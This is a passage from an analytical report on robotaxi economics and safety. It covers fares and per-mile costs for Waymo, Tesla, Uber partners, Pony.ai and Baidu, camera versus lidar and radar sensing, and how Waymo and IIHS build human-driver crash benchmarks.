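| Tesla | Not included | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank mostly because Uber got more expensive. Uber's average fare rose by $1.89, while Waymo's fell by 74 cents. Waymo riders also have no driver to tip, which narrows the remaining gap for people who usually tip.

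Tesla charged less than half what its rivals did, but it had an employee in every car. At $8.17 a ride, a car would need almost four rides an hour to cover a $30 hourly wage. If each rider waited 15 minutes mostly because the car was driving to them, four pickups would fill the hour and leave no time for the rides themselves. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) concludes that Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, as Uber and Lyft once did. The fares therefore reflect what Tesla was willing to lose to attract riders and are poor evidence of what its cars cost to run.

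Waymo is trying to earn more from its regular customers. In June it began inviting some riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join a $29.99 monthly membership (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Members get free cancellations, 10% of their fares back as credit, and priority when the app assigns cars. The credit covers the fee for a member who spends $300 a month, or about 15 rides at the average Bay Area fare. Because members get priority, other riders may wait longer when cars are scarce.

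On an ordinary Uber ride, much of the fare goes to the driver, who pays for the car and fuel out of it. On a driverless ride, that money goes to the car's owner, the insurer, the depot and the developer. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Waymo probably caused some of the decline, but Uber also cut its prices in California during that period.

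### A car on Uber after the take rate

A platform's take rate is the share of the fare it keeps. Uber and its robotaxi partners don't disclose their take rates, so this example uses 20%.

Suppose a Waymo-style car drives 120 paid miles a day on Waymo's own app at $2.50 a mile. Each mile costs $1.45, so the car makes $1.05 a mile, or $126 a day. If Uber could find the car 30% more work, the advantage Uber claims, the car would drive 156 paid miles a day. But Uber would keep 50 cents of each mile's fare, leaving Waymo 55 cents a mile, or $86 a day, which is $40 less than on its own app.

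The two would be equal at a take rate of about 10%, well below the 23% that Waymo could accept if extra trips cost nothing. Some costs, such as depot rent, don't grow with mileage, so the highest rate Waymo could accept is between those figures. A 30% increase in trips therefore probably wouldn't justify a typical commission for Waymo.

A developer whose own app brought in only 30 paid miles a day would still make more on Uber, $86 a day per car instead of about $32.

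More companies will share the money from Uber's Lucid robotaxis. At $75,000 a car, the formula gives a cost of about $1.32 per paid mile. A fare of $2.50 a mile would leave $1.18 to split between Nuro's fee, the owner's profit and Uber's commission. If Uber owned the car, it would get both the profit and the commission, but it would also lose money on days when the car sat idle.

### Lending a car to the network

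Tesla's planned network of customers' cars would split the costs between Tesla and the owner. If the fare is $1.75 a mile and Tesla keeps 30%, the owner would receive about $1.23 and pay for wear, electricity, cleaning and insurance. Those expenses would come to 95 cents per paid mile if 60% of miles are paid, leaving the owner 28 cents per paid mile. With 40 paid miles on each of 250 working days, the owner would earn about $2,800 a year, before paying for the software.

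Tesla would keep 52 cents a mile and spend 15 cents of that on remote staff. It would be left with 37 cents a mile, more than the car's owner would make, without having to buy a car.

The owner's profit depends on the car staying busy, but a commuter's car has to be back at the office by five o'clock, just as fares go up. If paid miles fell to 45% of the total, the owner's cost per paid mile would rise to $1.27 and the owner would lose money on every trip, while Tesla would still make about 32 cents. The owner might not notice for years, because much of the cost is wear that only shows up when they sell the car. Under this plan, Tesla would want as many cars on the network as possible, including ones that lose money for their owners.

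### Break-even claims in China

Pony.ai has made the clearest claim that a robotaxi can pay for itself. In November 2025 it announced that its seventh-generation cars in Guangzhou had reached break-even, each taking in 299 yuan (about $42) a day from 23 rides. S&P Global's *Pony.ai achieves Gen-7 robo-taxi unit economics breakeven in Shenzhen* reported a second break-even claim. According to AutocarMax, each car in Shenzhen took in 338 yuan a day from 25 rides, while a human ride-hailing driver takes in about 257 yuan a day on average.

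Pony.ai's calculation covers the car itself fairly completely, including depreciation, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network costs. But the Guangzhou figure is an average over two weeks just after the commercial launch, when some customers may have been riding out of curiosity.

虎嗅's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) points out that the claim also leaves out head-office research, the cost of starting up in new cities and expansion abroad, which are much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research and development and had an operating loss of $68.7 million. Divided among its 2,768 robotaxis, the research alone comes to about $236 per car per day, nearly five times what a Shenzhen car takes in. Some of that research is for Pony.ai's trucks, but the gap is still large. If each car made a profit of $10 a day after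 its own costs, Pony.ai would need about 65,000 cars to cover the research.

Pony.ai sells cars to taxi companies, which then pay it for the technology. This brings in money sooner and moves the risk of idle cars to the buyers. Sales of products, mostly these cars, made up 46.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 39.3% a year earlier. Whether these sales continue depends on whether the buyers earn enough from their first cars to order more.

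For Baidu's service, Apollo Go, the broker Shenwan Hongyuan has estimated daily costs and income per car, which AutocarMax reproduces:

| Yuan per car per day | Fifth generation | Sixth generation (RT6) | Seventh generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | 480,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Total daily cost | 575 | 294 | 254 |
| Of which staff | 230 | 77 | Not given |
| Daily income | 240 | 288 | 320 |
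| Profit or loss | −335 | −6 | +66 |

Between the fifth and sixth generations, staff costs fall by 153 yuan a day, while depreciation and maintenance fall by 128 yuan, even though the newer car costs less than half as much. Reducing staff saves more than the cheaper car here too, even though wages are much lower in this country.

The profit on the seventh generation depends on the fare. The broker assumes 20 rides a day for every car but raises the fare from 1.5 yuan a kilometre to 2 for the seventh. At the old fare, the new car would lose 14 yuan a day. The breakdown also leaves out insurance. It therefore seems that Baidu's cars are close to covering their own running costs and that a small price war would push them back into loss.

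Neither company's result transfers easily to the United States. A fare of 2 yuan a kilometre is about 48 cents a mile, which would not cover the per-mile cost of any car in the American table above.

### A subscription needs no depot

A Tesla owner who subscribes to supervised driving pays $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, and Tesla keeps most of it because the owner also pays for the car. GM's Super Cruise works the same way.

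The Waymo-style car in the Uber example would make about $46,000 a year on Waymo's own app before research and head-office costs, the same as 39 subscribers. But Waymo would first have to spend $100,000 on the car, then find it a depot and about 20 riders a day. The car's earnings also depend heavily on the fare. At $1.75 a mile, in line with the Cybercab's fares in Austin, it would make about $13,000 a year, the same as 11 subscribers.

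Tesla's subscriptions bring in at most about $2.1 billion a year. To match that at $46,000 a car a year, Waymo would need about 45,000 cars, which is ten times its current fleet and would cost $4.5 billion. Subscriptions are easier to grow, but only among people who own a suitable car and don't mind watching the road.

Waymo has no software subscribers to help pay for its research. If the whole $2.05 billion that Alphabet's Other Bets division lost in the third quarter of 2026 were Waymo's, and its cars averaged five million miles a week, the loss would be about $30 per mile, far more than the 39-cent difference between a cheap car and an expensive one. To cover losses at that rate, Waymo would need roughly 180,000 more cars, each making $46,000 a year. Part of the loss comes from opening new cities. Waymo could reduce it by opening fewer, but then it would have fewer places to put those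 cars.

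## Can supervised customer cars become driverless?

Tesla's plan for a network of customers' cars depends on a software update that lets owners stop watching the road. Elon Musk told shareholders on December 3, 2026 that he was 99% confident this would happen soon. He expects unsupervised driving to work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

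Tesla believes that cameras, one large neural network and driving examples from millions of cars are enough for a car to drive itself on any road. Waymo, GM and many others think a car with nobody supervising it also needs lidar and radar. Waymo adds that supervised miles can't show how the software will behave on its own. A carmaker could fit lidar to every family car and still not know how the software would perform without a driver watching.

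### What each sensor measures

Software can read signs and brake lights from camera images, but it has to estimate distance from an object's apparent size and how the view changes as the car moves. Lidar and radar measure distance directly. Radar can also measure speed, because a moving object changes the frequency of the echo.

The table draws on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) and the ratings in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025).

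| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Weaker | Works well, because it supplies its own light | Works well |
| Glare or low sun | Can lose part of the picture | Little affected | Little affected |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range, and droplets cause false echoes | Little affected |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocks the view | Blocks the laser | Weakens the signal |
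| Other weaknesses | Distance is only an estimate | Misses some dark surfaces that absorb the laser | Coarse detail; reflections create "ghost" objects |

Lidar does little to help a car see in fog, because its laser light has to cross the fog twice. In fog that limits visibility to 50 metres, about 12% of the light from a car 36 metres away reaches a camera directly, but only about 1% of a laser pulse remains after travelling to the car and back. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, far larger than the fog droplets, so they pass through.

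*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) tested how fog affects vehicle-detection software in simulated traffic. A camera system trained in clear weather scored 0.69 in those conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.27 in dense fog. When it was trained on foggy images instead, it scored 0.65. Most of the loss therefore came from the training, which supports Tesla's view that more varied examples can make up for a poor image. Adding radar to a system that already had cameras and lidar raised its dense-fog score by less than 0.01, although the radar faced only forwards.

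The simulation left out pedestrians, who are harder to see than cars. Radar also did better in another simulated test, described in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026). In fog, a system with radar and cameras scored up to 65 out of 100, while one with lidar and cameras scored about 33.

Cameras do worst at long range. The system in *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) reached 92% of the detection performance of lidar-based systems, but worked only up to 50 or 60 metres, compared with more than 100 for lidar. A car at 70 mph covers 60 metres in about two seconds. Tesla's system is surely better than this research project, but it also has to estimate distance from camera images.

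Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras may be enough to match human drivers or to build a driver-assistance product. But he says that for a company aiming to do much better than humans, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (Rivers, 2026, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*). He gave the example of a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar picked out a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely detect.

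The best argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail at different times. Suppose cameras miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and lidar once in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in ten million encounters. The gain is smaller in fog, which affects both.

Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. This is a real problem, since radar sometimes detects objects that aren't there. But a disagreement is also a sign that something is wrong, and a car with only cameras gets less of that warning.

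A taxi company can keep its cars off the road in fog, as Waymo did during the November storms. Sudden problems, such as a low sun over a junction, are harder to avoid. Customers' cars also get dirtier than taxis, which have depot staff to clean their cameras. When mud covers a lens, a supervised system can ask the driver to take over, but a driverless car has to stop unless another sensor covers the same view.

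### One network from camera to steering wheel

Early self-driving systems split the work among many programs. One might find pedestrians, another read traffic lights and a third choose a path, often by rules that engineers had written. An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn sensor data into steering and speed. Training adjusts the whole network to bring its output closer to what a good driver did. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says these adjustments "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

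A network can learn from human drivers how to make judgements that engineers would struggle to cover with rules. If a large puddle covers the lane, a driver may go through it or briefly move into the oncoming lane, depending on the puddle's depth and the traffic. Wayve, a British developer, has pursued this method since 2017, when most of the industry relied on hand-written code, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

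The drawback is that nobody can easily tell why the network chose a path or predict when it will choose a bad one. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says the pure end-to-end systems Waymo tried did not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo now uses a few large networks and a separate system that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any path that risks a collision.

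Tesla replies that its network is not a black box. The network can also produce a 3D picture of the surroundings, which engineers use to find out what went wrong and fix the next version. Waymo's check, by contrast, works during the drive. But it can only block a collision with something the sensors have detected, so Waymo still needs good perception.

Waymo stands to gain from this argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record of driverless miles. Thirumalai may still be right, but Waymo has not published the test results that would let outsiders check.

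### What millions of cars add

Tesla's strongest advantage is its data. Teslarati reports that, according to Elluswamy, Tesla customers' cars generate 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly half an hour for each car Tesla has sold, so the figure seems to cover everything the cars could record. Waymo's 4,488 cars would produce less than a fortieth of that even if they drove day and night.

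The difference in mileage matters most for rare events. At an average of 30 mph, Tesla's fleet would cover about 130 million miles a day. It would encounter an event that happens once every ten million miles, such as a mattress falling off a truck ahead, about 13 times a day. Waymo, at six million miles a week, would encounter one about every 12 days.

Tesla can't store all of this, and most of it shows people driving normally down familiar roads. Its cars therefore run small programs called triggers that detect unusual moments, such as a complicated junction or a pedestrian who moves unexpectedly, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools*. When a trigger fires, the car saves the clip so that Tesla can train on it. This limits what Tesla can learn, because its engineers may never see an event that no trigger recognises.

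Recordings of human drivers also contain few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely do it. If the software drifts slightly, the camera view will be one that was rare in its training, so it may steer a little worse and end up with a view that is even less familiar.

Simulation helps because the software's own mistakes determine what it encounters next. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used real recordings to train a driving network in simulation. One simulator shifts the recorded images to match the car's new position, and another uses a neural network to generate the view.

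Tesla has a similar tool that generates images for all eight cameras at once. Engineers can add a pedestrian, make another car cut in, or replay an old failure to check whether new software handles it, according to Merritt's social media summary of Elluswamy's October 2025 talk. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of the work because a network can do well on recorded data and then fail on the road.

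Waymo has run tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, as real drivers would. Simulation partly makes up for Waymo's smaller fleet, because engineers can turn one recorded near miss into thousands of variations. They still need real-world driving to discover events they haven't thought of.

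### What the supervisor hides

When a driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. In August 2026, a Tesla owner reported that the latest version of FSD failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). A crash count would omit this incident because the car didn't hit the train.

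Developers can estimate some of these hidden crashes. In 2020 Waymo published a review of 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained employee at the wheel. For each time the employee took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. The cars had been in 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added another 29 that the employees had prevented.

Waymo still puts employees behind the wheel before it opens a city, so it clearly finds supervised miles useful. But those employees are trained, and Waymo can review every takeover. Tesla could run the same simulations on its customers' takeovers because its cars can save the video, but it hasn't published how many crashes those takeovers prevented.

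Waymo says that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It argues that drivers correct small problems without noticing, perhaps by touching the accelerator when the car hesitates, so the software's designers learn about those problems only once the car has no driver.

Supervisors also pay less attention as the car improves. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Google ran into the same problem in 2013 when it lent employees cars that drove themselves on highways. Cameras in the cars filmed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. Google dropped driver assistance and decided to build a car that needed no supervisor, a project that became Waymo.

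Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver catches only 90 out of 100. It also crashes once every 100,000 miles, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Carmakers try to keep drivers alert with a camera that checks where they are looking. The camera detects a driver who is reading a phone, but it is worse at detecting one who is looking at the road without paying attention.

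### Miles between interventions

Companies and fans often measure progress by the average number of miles between interventions, the moments when the human takes over. In 2024 Musk promised that the next version of FSD would bring a "5X to 10X improvement in miles per intervention", according to *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* (2024). He didn't give the baseline figure.

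The measure is useful for comparing two versions of the software with the same drivers on the same roads. It works badly for comparing companies, because people take over for different reasons. One driver takes over because the car has missed an exit, which isn't dangerous. Another doesn't notice that the car nearly hit a cyclist, so nobody records an intervention. Owners can also avoid the system on roads where they expect trouble, which raises the average without improving the software.

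One owner's experience is weak evidence that a car is ready to drive alone. If a system needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 120,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a decade, and might sincerely tell friends that the car never makes a mistake. But 10,000 of these cars driving the same distance with nobody in the driver's seat would have about 1,000 crashes a year.

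Each step in reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, also takes about ten times as much work as the last, according to Dolgov. Going from one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles to one every million takes three tenfold improvements, and the last depends on mistakes that are too rare for most drivers ever to see.

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to North American customers on November 21, 2026. It says the new version handles key safety scenarios 25 times better than the last one, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That could be a big improvement, but Tesla chose the scenarios, and the figure doesn't measure how many miles the car can go between dangerous mistakes.

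### Has any customer car made the jump?

No carmaker has yet turned an ordinary customer's car into a driverless one. GM's Super Cruise still needs the driver to supervise it after nine years, and Mercedes and BMW have withdrawn their eyes-off systems.

Tesla's own taxis are the best evidence that supervised customer cars can become driverless, because they have no lidar and some are Model Ys, which customers can also buy. They now carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Crash records are needed to judge whether they are as safe as Waymo's cars.

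Tesla's software also copes well with new places under human supervision. Customers use FSD across the United States and in more than a dozen markets worldwide, often on roads that no Tesla engineer has visited. But Tesla has removed the supervisor only in areas that it prepared individually, as it has had to gain confidence city by city that the car is safe unsupervised.

Waymo has shown that driverless operation can spread too, as its system now works in 15 metropolitan areas. It maps each area first, which takes time but lets it offer driverless rides from the first public trip. Wayve's approach doesn't need detailed maps and could be the quickest way into new cities. But its London cars still carry safety monitors, so it hasn't yet tested that advantage in a driverless service.

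The two camps have started to borrow from each other. Waymo has replaced many small programs with a few large networks, as Tesla did earlier. It treats its maps as another input alongside sensor data, and uses a model that processes both images and language to help interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic. Waymo still needed a recall in November after its software misread an officer's hand signal.

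Tesla has moved closer to Waymo's approach to maps. In 2019 Musk said the company had tried high-precision lane maps and abandoned them. In October 2026 Elluswamy told investors that Tesla was building its own maps from its fleet's data to fix errors with speed limits, parking and routes. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) argues that this makes Tesla's approach much the same as Waymo's. That slightly overstates the similarity, because a Tesla can still drive down a road that its maps get wrong, and so can reach new places sooner. But a wrong speed limit becomes dangerous when there is no driver to correct it.

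The main difference left is the sensors, and it matters more for Tesla than for its rivals. Waymo can leave sensors it doesn't need off its next car, as it did when it went from 29 cameras to 13, but if Tesla finds that it needs lidar, a software update can't add it to the millions of cars it has already sold.

Tesla's plan for customers' cars is also narrower than Musk's forecast. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), Elluswamy said the first step, due in the second quarter of 2027, would be for owners to add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet. The cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates.

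Part of the reason is that cars can get stuck. Tesla's staff can recover a stuck taxi remotely, but Musk told shareholders that this "would be dangerous functionality" to give to everyone on the internet. A family stranded in a car with no driver would need help from Tesla's staff, so Tesla would have to provide that help everywhere it let customers stop supervising.

Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, but that its release would depend on regulators, according to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). Customers' cars will probably first drive alone on streets where Tesla's taxis already operate. A regular driverless service in a town Tesla had not prepared would be much better evidence for its approach.

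## How driverless fleets compare with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Comparing that record with human drivers requires an estimate of how many injury crashes they would have had over the same distance on the same streets. Researchers call this estimate the human benchmark, and much of the debate about driverless safety is over how to calculate it.

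### Building a human benchmark

The basic crash rate is the number of vehicles in crashes divided by the miles driven. For human drivers, the crash counts come from police reports and the mileage from government traffic estimates.

Busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so comparisons with human drivers need to account for location. Waymo bases its human benchmark on crash records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. If 60% of its miles in a city were downtown, the downtown crash rate would get 60% of the weight in that city's benchmark.

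The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company counts only its own car. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 70% worse when compared with the lower figure.

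Researchers must also choose which crashes to compare. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a crash. Kusano (2023), a Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but its comparison for minor crashes was inconclusive.

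Tow-aways are a poor measure for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, because companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if only a sensor is broken. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed federal reports from all the robotaxi companies and found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Injuries and airbag deployments are better measures because they mean roughly the same thing whether a human or a computer is driving.

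NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, counting every 68 reported crashes as 100. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

### Waymo's September 2026 figures

On September 24, 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer. An 82% reduction that equals 841 crashes implies about 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones. Multiplying Waymo's published rate for each area by its miles there gives the same totals:

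| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% |
| Total | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash also fits. Without head-on and reversing crashes, it adds up to 167 against 989 expected.

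Waymo assumed that each of the 841 crashes would have hurt at least one person, so it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The assumption is reasonable, but 841 is still the difference between a count and an estimate, so it depends on the benchmark used for the estimate.

San Francisco has a large effect on Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes. The area supplied 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction would be 73% without San Francisco, or 74% with San Francisco but without the correction for unreported crashes. Removing both still leaves a reduction of about 60%, so only a much larger flaw in the comparison would eliminate the difference.

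Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust the human figure for unreported ones. Its cars were in about 80 of these crashes, compared with 437 expected for human drivers, which is also an 82% reduction.

Another objection is that many Waymos have nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts someone. The airbag figure also helps answer this objection, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not it has passengers. Waymo also counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

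Empty cars also add traffic. In California, only 52% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had a rider on board. Dividing all of its injury crashes by those miles alone would raise its rate from 0.67 to about 1.3 per million miles, still about a third of the human benchmark of 3.77.

Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
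|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. A driverless car can avoid most intersection crashes because it obeys red lights and has no driver who could be drunk, but it can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind while it is stopped at a light.

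Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes a driver who fled into San Francisco, sideswiped two vehicles, one of them a Waymo, and then hit two pedestrians on the pavement. As of mid-2024, that was the only crash Waymo had classified as causing a serious injury. The comparison is fair because the human benchmark also includes drivers who weren't at fault, but it doesn't measure how often a car causes a crash.

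The reduction was also 82% in Waymo's release covering data through March 2026 and in the one before it. These are running totals, so a recent decline could be hard to see. But the total number of avoided crashes grew from 544 at the end of 2025 to 841 in June 2026, over about 100 million more miles. That is 3.0 avoided crashes per million added miles, compared with 3.2 before, so there is little sign of a decline.

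The larger gap is geographical, since all 271 million miles come from five areas and Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison for the other ten places it serves. Most of those opened in 2026 and have too few miles for a comparison.

### The journal study and the insurance claims

Waymo's method has been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in Traffic Injury Prevention. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Waymo has reported similar results over nearly five times as many miles.

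The researchers work for Waymo. Peer reviewers check whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, but they don't verify the crash counts or mileage.

In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with data on human drivers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile.

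Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police, and they reflect fault more closely, since people usually claim against the driver they blame. The study also tested whether Waymo's advantage came only from having newer cars. Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, many of which have automatic emergency braking.

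Swiss Re has its own reputation to protect, but it worked on the study as Waymo's partner, not as an outside auditor. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid, and several Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

In July 2026 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison of driverless fleets with human drivers. They studied federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes in which a person had been driving, which left 736 crashes.

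Three researchers then read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. Two of them had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymos driving with nobody at the wheel. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and allowing for chance, the reduction could plausibly be between 60% and 75%.

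The IIHS and Waymo found very different injury crash rates but almost the same reduction. The IIHS put Waymo at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers at 1.49, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own figures were 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo counts any alleged injury in its own crashes and adds unreported crashes to the human rate, while the IIHS counts only what people would normally report for both. The similar reductions are good evidence that neither counting method produced the result.

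The studies disagree more about San Francisco, where the IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. Its benchmark for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, but Waymo was driving mostly in the city, where streets are denser. That probably makes the IIHS figure too low. Waymo's estimate of 90% fewer injury crashes there depends on its own weighting of neighbourhoods, which may make it too high.

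#### Why Austin looked different

The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was about 4% higher than that of human drivers. The figure is based on two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher.

Waymo was still testing in Austin when the earlier result was recorded, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The earlier Austin sample was too small to support a conclusion about the cars' safety in either direction.

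Waymo had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, 41% against 27%, which TechSpot also found surprising. This doesn't show that the cars see badly in the dark, because robotaxis probably do more of their driving at night, when people go out, and the IIHS had no data on mileage by time of day.

#### How independent is it?

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) described the IIHS study as independent. The analysis was independent, in that IIHS paid for the work, chose its own method and decided which crashes to count. But Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports.

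| Study | Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, September 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | Police records, adjusted by area and for unreported crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | Waymo | 56.7 million | Police records, adjusted in the same way | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims |
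| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | Police records, unadjusted | 68% fewer reportable crashes |

Two of the IIHS researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had also written a checklist for this kind of study with staff from Waymo and Swiss Re. A small field needs common standards, so this collaboration isn't a sign of bias.

Waymo would take a serious legal risk if it hid an injury crash, since federal law requires the reports and NHTSA can investigate. The wording of the reports is a subtler problem, because a language model that Jang used to read them tended to accept the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of them from the written accounts. Human readers may be harder to sway, but the IIHS researchers also used those accounts to judge who hit whom.

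Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to study rear-end crashes. Human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they are hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front only about 12% as often as they were hit from behind. The IIHS similarly found that Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

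### Average drivers and good drivers

All these benchmarks include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A lower crash rate than the benchmarks shows that replacing an average mile of human driving with a Waymo mile reduces crashes. It doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person or a professional driver.

For the public, the average human driver is the more useful comparison, because real traffic includes drunk drivers. A careful driver choosing between their own car and a robotaxi has a better reason to object to that comparison. Waymo says that nobody publishes the miles driven by sober or attentive drivers, and that there is no public record of crashes and miles for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. When it tests its software, Waymo uses a simulated driver who is always alert, but it can't turn that into a crash rate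 on real roads.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's taxi service opened in June 2025, six months after the IIHS data end. Tesla must send NHTSA the same kind of crash reports as Waymo, but outsiders can do much less with Tesla's.

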